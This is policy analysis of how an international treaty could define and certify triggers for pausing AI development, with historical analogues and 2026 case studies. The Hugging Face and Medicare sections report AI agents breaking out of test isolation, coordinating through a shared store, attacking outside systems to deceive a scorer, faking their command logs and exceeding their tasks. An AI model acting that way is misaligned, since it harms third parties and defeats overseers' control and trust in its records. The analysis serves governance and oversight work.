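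METR published its own estimate on the same day, November 5. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team agreed that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

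If a treaty had set its trigger at exactly two, the main analysis would have left it unclear whether the trigger had been met. The top of the confidence interval meets it, but the central estimate and the bottom do not. Drafters would have to specify which of these counts, and fix the method of analysis, before anyone knew the results.

They would also have to specify which models count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's public models alone could appear to show a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A company could therefore stay below a trigger based on public models by delaying releases while using its best systems in-house. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and a treaty should do the same.

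But outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said this evidence could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is sensible, but it makes the problem worse for a treaty, because the evidence that would best convince China that an American company had met a trigger would also most help Chinese companies catch up.

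On November 10, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The document describing its newest model, dated the day before, said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, had already argued from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

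The word "expect" lets a company act early. By the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic redacted those too. In a treaty, the same word would let a government declare that its own companies were far from the trigger, or that its rival's were about to reach it.

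A company could also dispute the comparison by choosing an unusually fast period as its baseline, which would make later progress look less dramatic, or by crediting the acceleration to new staff. The second argument could be honest. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. A treaty could instead apply whenever progress doubled, whatever the cause. That would be easier to check, but a company might then set off the trigger just by buying more chips.

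### Expert judgement

Experts can consider all the available evidence, including kinds that no formula anticipated. To game their assessment, a company would have to influence what evidence they see or who is chosen as an expert, because keeping one number low wouldn't be enough.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outside experts can depend on the company they are examining. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this, and none of it shows that Anthropic improperly influenced the result. But a company facing a compulsory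 pause would have much more reason to exploit that dependence.

A treaty could give experts a legal right to the data, restrict them from taking jobs with the companies they assess, and ask them narrow questions. It could also require them to record dated forecasts, so that governments could see whose judgement had been reliable. These records would probably show that even well-informed experts make mistakes. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

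### Argentina's growth and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2005 and 2010, Argentina gave its creditors securities that would pay more if its economy did well. Fountain Court's *Commercial Court decides EUR 1.33 billion Argentina sovereign debt claim* (2023) explains that payment depended on the level and growth of gross domestic product (GDP) compared with a base case. In March 2014, Argentina changed the base year of its GDP statistics from 1993 to 2004. On the new measure, the economy grew about 3.0 per cent in 2013, short of the roughly 3.2 per cent needed for a payment, so Argentina paid nothing for that year.

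Some of the investors sued in London and alleged that Argentina had rebased its GDP to avoid paying, according to Brattle, a consulting firm that worked for them. Argentina also had a legitimate reason to revise its figures, since the International Monetary Fund had censured it in 2013 for inaccurate statistics. The contract included a formula for adjusting the base case if the base year changed, but the two sides disagreed about what the formula meant.

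In *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023), the High Court ruled for the investors and ordered Argentina to pay €1.33 billion plus interest. 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024) reports that Argentina lost its appeal on June 12, 2024. The payment had been due more than nine years earlier.

The party that would have to pay also produced the statistic. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if it relied on companies' own benchmark scores. The adjustment formula gave the investors something to enforce, but it did not prevent a long dispute. Such a delay would be harder to remedy under an AI treaty, because a court can add interest to a late payment but can't undo a training run that should have stopped nine years earlier. Drafters should name the exact version of any index they use and require the parties to keep calculating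 that version after a new one appears.

The World Bank's pandemic bonds failed even though nobody tampered with the measurements. The bank sold $320 million of the bonds in 2017. Investors earned high interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, some or all of their money would go to poor countries. The conditions relied on public figures reported through the World Health Organization, so an independent firm could check them without much judgement.

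They were also strict. For Ebola, they required at least 20 deaths in a second country. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but almost all of them died there, so the bonds paid nothing. For COVID-19, the conditions included a twelve-week waiting period and a test of how fast cases were growing. The independent firm did not confirm that the outbreak had met these conditions until mid-April 2020, about eleven weeks after the WHO had declared an international emergency. The bonds and related insurance contracts then paid about $196 million to 64 countries.

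Each condition made sense to investors who did not want to lose their money over a small outbreak, but together the conditions made the trigger slow and likely to miss real emergencies. Governments afraid of an unnecessary AI pause would be tempted to add similar conditions, for instance that the pause applies only after an AI system has copied itself in two countries.

### How many alarms would be false

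A looser trigger catches more real dangers, but it also goes off more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a real danger arises in 2 per cent of years. The trigger catches 80 per cent of these dangers, but it also goes off in 5 per cent of safe years. Over 1,000 such years, the results would be:

| | Dangerous years | Safe years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger goes off | 16 | 49 | 65 |
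| The trigger does not go off | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| **Total** | **20** | **980** | **1,000** |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about one in four. Safe years outnumber dangerous ones 49 to 1, so even a trigger with a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The trigger might still be worth having. If every pause following a real alarm prevented a disaster, 65 pauses would prevent 16 disasters, so the trigger would do more good than harm as long as a disaster was more than about four times as harmful as a pause. Most people who fear an AI catastrophe would readily accept that ratio. The political problem is harder, because three out of four pauses would look like mistakes afterwards. Over ten safe years, the parties would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a single expensive one might persuade a government to leave.

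Gaming makes this worse. Suppose companies learn to hide dangerous capabilities, so that the trigger catches only 40 per cent of dangers but still goes off just as often in safe years. The parties would get 8 real alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one in seven would be real. Governments would miss more of the dangers and have less reason to believe the alarms they did get.

A second check helps a good deal. The first alarm could lead to a short freeze and intensive testing, with a long pause only if the tests confirmed the danger. If the tests confirmed 90 per cent of real alarms and wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false ones, about 14 real alarms and 5 false ones would remain, so three out of four long pauses would be justified. However, the tests would miss one or two real dangers that the first alarm had caught.

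Anthropic's policy similarly suggests supplementing its research threshold with earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that call for milder precautions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the company's February revision as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Such flexibility also makes it easier to do too little, so a treaty with graded responses would have to specify exactly what happens at each stage.

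### Accurate triggers and triggers that everyone can check

The four measures fit fairly well with the trade-off between accuracy and verifiability that Finke found in conditions for lifting limits:

| Measure | How well it tracks danger | How easily rivals can check it | Main way to stay below it | Best response in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly, and worse each year | Fairly easily, from chip and power records | Use better algorithms or move computation from training to use | Revise the threshold often and count all computation that improves a model |
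| Test results | Moderately | With access to the model | Leave capabilities untested or test them badly | Count missing results as positive and let outsiders choose the tests |
| Speed-up of AI research | Well, for the danger of runaway progress | With difficulty, since the best evidence is secret | Keep strong models in-house or dispute the baseline | Include internal models and fix the method in advance |
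| Expert judgement | Potentially best | Only by trusting the experts | Withhold evidence or influence the experts | Guarantee access and ask narrow questions |

For deciding when limits should end, Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability below national sovereignty. That order is harder to defend for a trigger that starts a pause. If limits end too late, the parties lose some benefits from AI. But if a government can't tell whether its rival has reached the trigger, it may assume the rival has and is hiding it, and stop complying with the agreement.

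Governments could use several measures in sequence rather than choose one. They would first use compute to identify the largest projects, since inspectors can check it without learning many secrets. Those projects would then have to undergo tests and open their research records, and a confirmed danger would start the pause. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty works roughly like this, though it does not specify which results should lead to a pause.

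A sequence can still miss a dangerous model if it is trained with too little compute to trigger the tests. Drafters could set the compute threshold well below the level they consider dangerous, because crossing it would lead only to an inspection, and a needless inspection is far less disruptive than a needless pause. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, but a developer would find it harder to hide a dangerous project among the small ones.

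## Who decides that a trigger has been met

Inspections and tests can show that an AI project is dangerous, but a dormant pause stays dormant until someone with the authority to do so finds that the trigger has occurred. Drafters have five main options:

| Decider | Who can force activation | Who can block it | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Only someone who can influence the measurement | Whoever controls the measurement | The pause starts if the published figure crosses the line |
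| Any single party | Every party | Nobody | No pause |
| Expert panel | A majority of the experts | Half of the experts, or a company that withholds evidence | No pause |
| Majority vote of the parties | A majority | Half of the parties | No pause |
| Unanimity | Nobody alone | Any party | No pause |

If the United States and China are the only parties, a majority vote is the same as unanimity. In a larger treaty, other countries could outvote either power, which neither is likely to accept. An automatic rule needs no vote, but someone still has to publish the figure it depends on.

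Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two governments has a 60 per cent chance of accepting that the trigger has occurred after a truly dangerous incident, and a 20 per cent chance of claiming so after a harmless one. Suppose also that each of five experts judges an incident correctly 80 per cent of the time. If everyone decides independently, the results are:

| Decider | Pause after a dangerous incident | Pause after a harmless one |
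|---|---|---|
| Either government alone | 84% | 36% |
| Both governments together | 36% | 4% |
| A majority of the five experts | 94% | 6% |

The panel does best because it errs only when three experts make the same mistake. But experts who all rely on one company's records will tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the panel would be no better than a single expert, and its figures would be 80 and 20 per cent.

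Letting either government act alone could also produce more false alarms than the table shows. In the earlier example, the leading country lost 10 from a pause and the country behind gained 2, apart from the safety benefit. The country behind would therefore gain from a pause even if it knew the alarm was false.

Drafters can shift power without changing who votes by changing the default that applies when the parties disagree. If any complaint starts a pause and both governments must agree to cancel it, either government can keep the pause going alone. The UN Security Council reversed the default in this way for its sanctions on Iran.

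### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated. But a normal resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could have blocked a resolution to restore them.

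The negotiators therefore had the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015):

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
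3. If the Council does not adopt the resolution, the old sanctions apply again after the thirtieth day.

Britain, France or the United States could thus send a notification and then veto the resolution that would have stopped the sanctions. Nobody had to prove a breach to a court or panel. The other states could prevent the sanctions only by resolving the complaint to the notifying state's satisfaction. As safeguards, the right to use the procedure expired after ten years, in October 2025, and the nuclear deal had its own dispute procedure. Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, describes this dispute procedure as a first stage lasting up to 35 days. Both stages together could take 65 days.

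The United States left the deal in May 2018 but tried to use the snapback on August 20, 2020, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered letters declaring that Iran was in breach. Washington argued that it still had the right to do this because Resolution 2231 named it as a participant. According to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), thirteen of the fifteen members replied that a state lost that right when it left the deal. The Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, declined to act because the members did not agree.

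The United States announced in September 2020 that UN sanctions on Iran were back, but almost nobody else treated them as in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions* recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he would take no action because of "uncertainty" over their status. The Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

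Britain, France and Germany had never left the deal, and on August 28, 2025 they sent their own notification. On September 19 the Council voted nine to four against continuing the sanctions relief, with two abstentions. Russia and China proposed a six-month extension a week later, with the same result, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records. The UN Secretariat treated the old sanctions as restored from September 27.

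Russia and China rejected this. One objection, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), was that the Europeans had bypassed the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had already invoked it in January 2020. In December 2025, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*, Russia and China argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October and that the Council no longer had a mandate to discuss Iran's nuclear programme.

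The dispute has kept the UN from enforcing the sanctions properly. At a meeting in June 2026, Russia and China voted against holding the discussion, and Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on Iran temporarily because the sanctions committee could not, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. In September the committee still had no chair or panel of experts, and Russia's ambassador said Moscow would not allow the sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

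The reversed default prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions, but they could still refuse to carry them out. World Trade Organization rules have a similar weakness. Members adopt a trade ruling unless they all object, so the losing country cannot veto it. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. Since then, a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore let inspectors keep their posts and funding unless the parties agree otherwise.

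The rules allowed one state to restore the sanctions, but one attempt failed when thirteen members opposed it, and another succeeded when nine voted against continuing the relief. Two cases can't show how much the majority mattered, since the failed American claim was also legally weaker. Both times, the Secretariat, which had no vote, made an important difference by deciding whether to act as though the sanctions were in force. An AI treaty should name an official who certifies that a pause has begun, and specify whether a party that has given notice to leave can still trigger one.

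Another difference is that the Iranian snapback mainly hurt Iran, whereas an AI pause would also apply to the country that activated it. That would discourage the leader in AI from activating a pause frivolously, but it would discourage a country that is far behind much less.

### Health emergencies and the Emergency Platform

Under the International Health Regulations, one official, the director-general of the World Health Organization, decides whether to declare an international health emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. The country where the outbreak began has a right to be consulted but no veto. The director-general can also consider reports from sources other than governments and ask a government to verify them.

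The committee has sometimes been slow or divided. It advised three times against declaring an emergency during the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, before the WHO declared one in July 2019. On January 23, 2020, its members disagreed about whether COVID-19 was an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited another week to declare one. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway, which shows that one person can make the decision when the committee is divided.

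Governments probably tolerate this power because a declaration obliges them to do little. The recommendations it lets the director-general issue are not binding. In January 2020 the WHO advised against restricting travel, and many countries restricted it anyway. Governments have been wary even of letting an official call them to a meeting automatically. In 2021, Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a temporary arrangement to bring governments, UN agencies and others together after a "complex global shock". In a 2023 policy brief, he asked the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene the platform automatically if a shock was severe enough. Possible shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace. Many governments resisted the automatic part, and some feared that it would bypass member states or encroach on the Security Council. In the Pact for the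 Future, adopted in September 2024, governments only asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authority and in consultation with them.

Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Washington and Beijing have modelled their AI arrangements too closely on the Cold War hotline. A few states hold nuclear weapons and control them through chains of command, but most AI risks are not confined or controlled in this way. The comparison with disease is useful for incident triggers because the first evidence of an AI incident may come from a company or a victim rather than a government.

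### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

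OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they could all install software from the same internal store. On July 8, one agent that was stuck on its task began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they mistakenly believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive the system. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Early reports had suggested they simply wanted to steal the answers.

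The evidence was divided between the two companies, and neither understood it at first:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI began investigating a failure of the software store and later rebuilt it | OpenAI's security staff, who did not grasp the significance of the message board |
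| July 10–12 | Agents found Hugging Face passwords online and took over parts of its systems | Hugging Face, in part |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack but did not know which model was responsible | The public |
| July 19–20 | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the attack | OpenAI |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

The OpenAI entries come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but did not rate it serious enough to alert the staff on call. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not turned it on for these tests.

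### The Medicare breach

The Australian government waited much longer to learn about an incident on its own systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on emails and texts released to Australia's parliament. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

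OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, 83 days after the breach, it emailed the government agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

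On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident. The Australian government did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of the government's systems five weeks earlier.

Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reported that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had seen only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

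### Whether either incident would have activated a pause

Suppose a treaty among the United States, China, Australia and others had been in force, with a pause that applied once an AI system escaped its developer's control. The probable results are:

| Decider | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | Probably yes, but not before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 | Unclear, and not before September |
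| Any single party | Yes, if one government wanted a pause | Yes, if Australia or another party wanted one |
| Expert panel | Plausibly, by late August | Probably not |
| Majority vote | Doubtful | Very unlikely |
| Unanimity | No | No |

The invented clause on self-copying would probably not have applied to either incident. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the model apparently stayed on OpenAI's computers. The Medicare agent would be hard to classify even under a broader trigger, because it exceeded its task but may never have been out of OpenAI's reach. An automatic rule would need a definition of "escape" that settled such cases in advance.

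Under unanimity, the United States would almost certainly have blocked a pause, because Trump dismissed calls for a slower pace that September. Under a majority vote, many governments would have hesitated to stop American and Chinese AI projects over an attack that hurt nobody. Under the single-party rule, Australia could have activated a pause alone, but its acting prime minister was assuring the public that the breach was minor.

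The METR and Redwood investigation resembled a treaty panel. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and published on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. By then OpenAI had paused some of its training and begun to resume it. A treaty panel working on that schedule would have been too late to start the pause, though it could have decided whether the pause should continue.

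OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine. They spent six days on its premises and could answer only seven agreed questions. The questions did not cover how far the security breach had gone, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A treaty panel would need to know all of this. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators said it made no important redactions beyond those they noted.

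A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. That is a fair criticism of the investigation's terms, but the investigators received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the first set proved incomplete. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to deeper investigation. A treaty could make this compulsory and require companies to preserve the models involved.

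The rule suggested earlier, that a missing test result counts as positive, should also cover withheld incident records. Otherwise, a developer could prevent activation by staying silent. OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case would have prevented it for at least four weeks.

### How a rival might have read the evidence

For five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, outsiders knew that someone had used previously unknown security flaws to break into a major AI company, but not who. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing might well have suspected American intelligence. OpenAI's explanation would then have looked like a cover story, and the best evidence for it would have been records that OpenAI controlled.

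Those records could also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues report that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command while it ran another. These were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators found no sign of successful large-scale tampering, though they could not rule it out. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and the model they used had taken part in the attack. A suspicious government could cite any of this to reject a panel's findings.

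Xinhua's report on the Medicare breach was calm and quoted Australian officials' reassurances. But Australia is an American ally, and the company had eventually informed it. A Chinese ministry that discovered an American AI agent in its systems after 83 days of silence would have had reason to think the silence was deliberate. Likewise, if China reported an escape by one of its own models and called for a pause, Washington might suspect a trick to slow the American front-runner in AI.

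Governments could reduce these suspicions by giving a joint panel copies of the evidence from both the developer and the victim. Hugging Face had its own forensic records, which the agents' developer did not control. A panel that could compare both sets of evidence would have much better grounds for calling an incident an accident.

### Who decides to open a shelf-ready draft

For a shelf-ready draft, the key decision is whether to start negotiating. Any government can propose talks, but it cannot force another to attend. If a treaty needs both the United States and China, either can keep the draft unsigned by doing nothing.

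Under this rule, leaders do not have to fit an incident to wording from years earlier, and they can respond to several incidents that are alarming only in combination. But they may also do little, as in 2026. The Hugging Face attack was public from July, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". The United States and China responded in September with a dialogue and an incident channel, not with negotiations on limits.

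Like a treaty panel, the two governments would also have depended on companies for their evidence. A leader who did not trust OpenAI's account could have refused to negotiate without giving a reason, while a party to a conditional commitment would at least have to dispute a finding.

Governments could agree now on a rule for calling a meeting, without agreeing on any limit. In June 1991, members of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe created such a procedure for emergencies. A state could ask another to explain a serious situation and expect an answer within 48 hours. If the answer did not settle the matter, the state could call a meeting within days if twelve other states supported it, even if the country concerned objected. When fighting broke out in Yugoslavia weeks later, the members used the procedure for the first time and met quickly, but the war continued.
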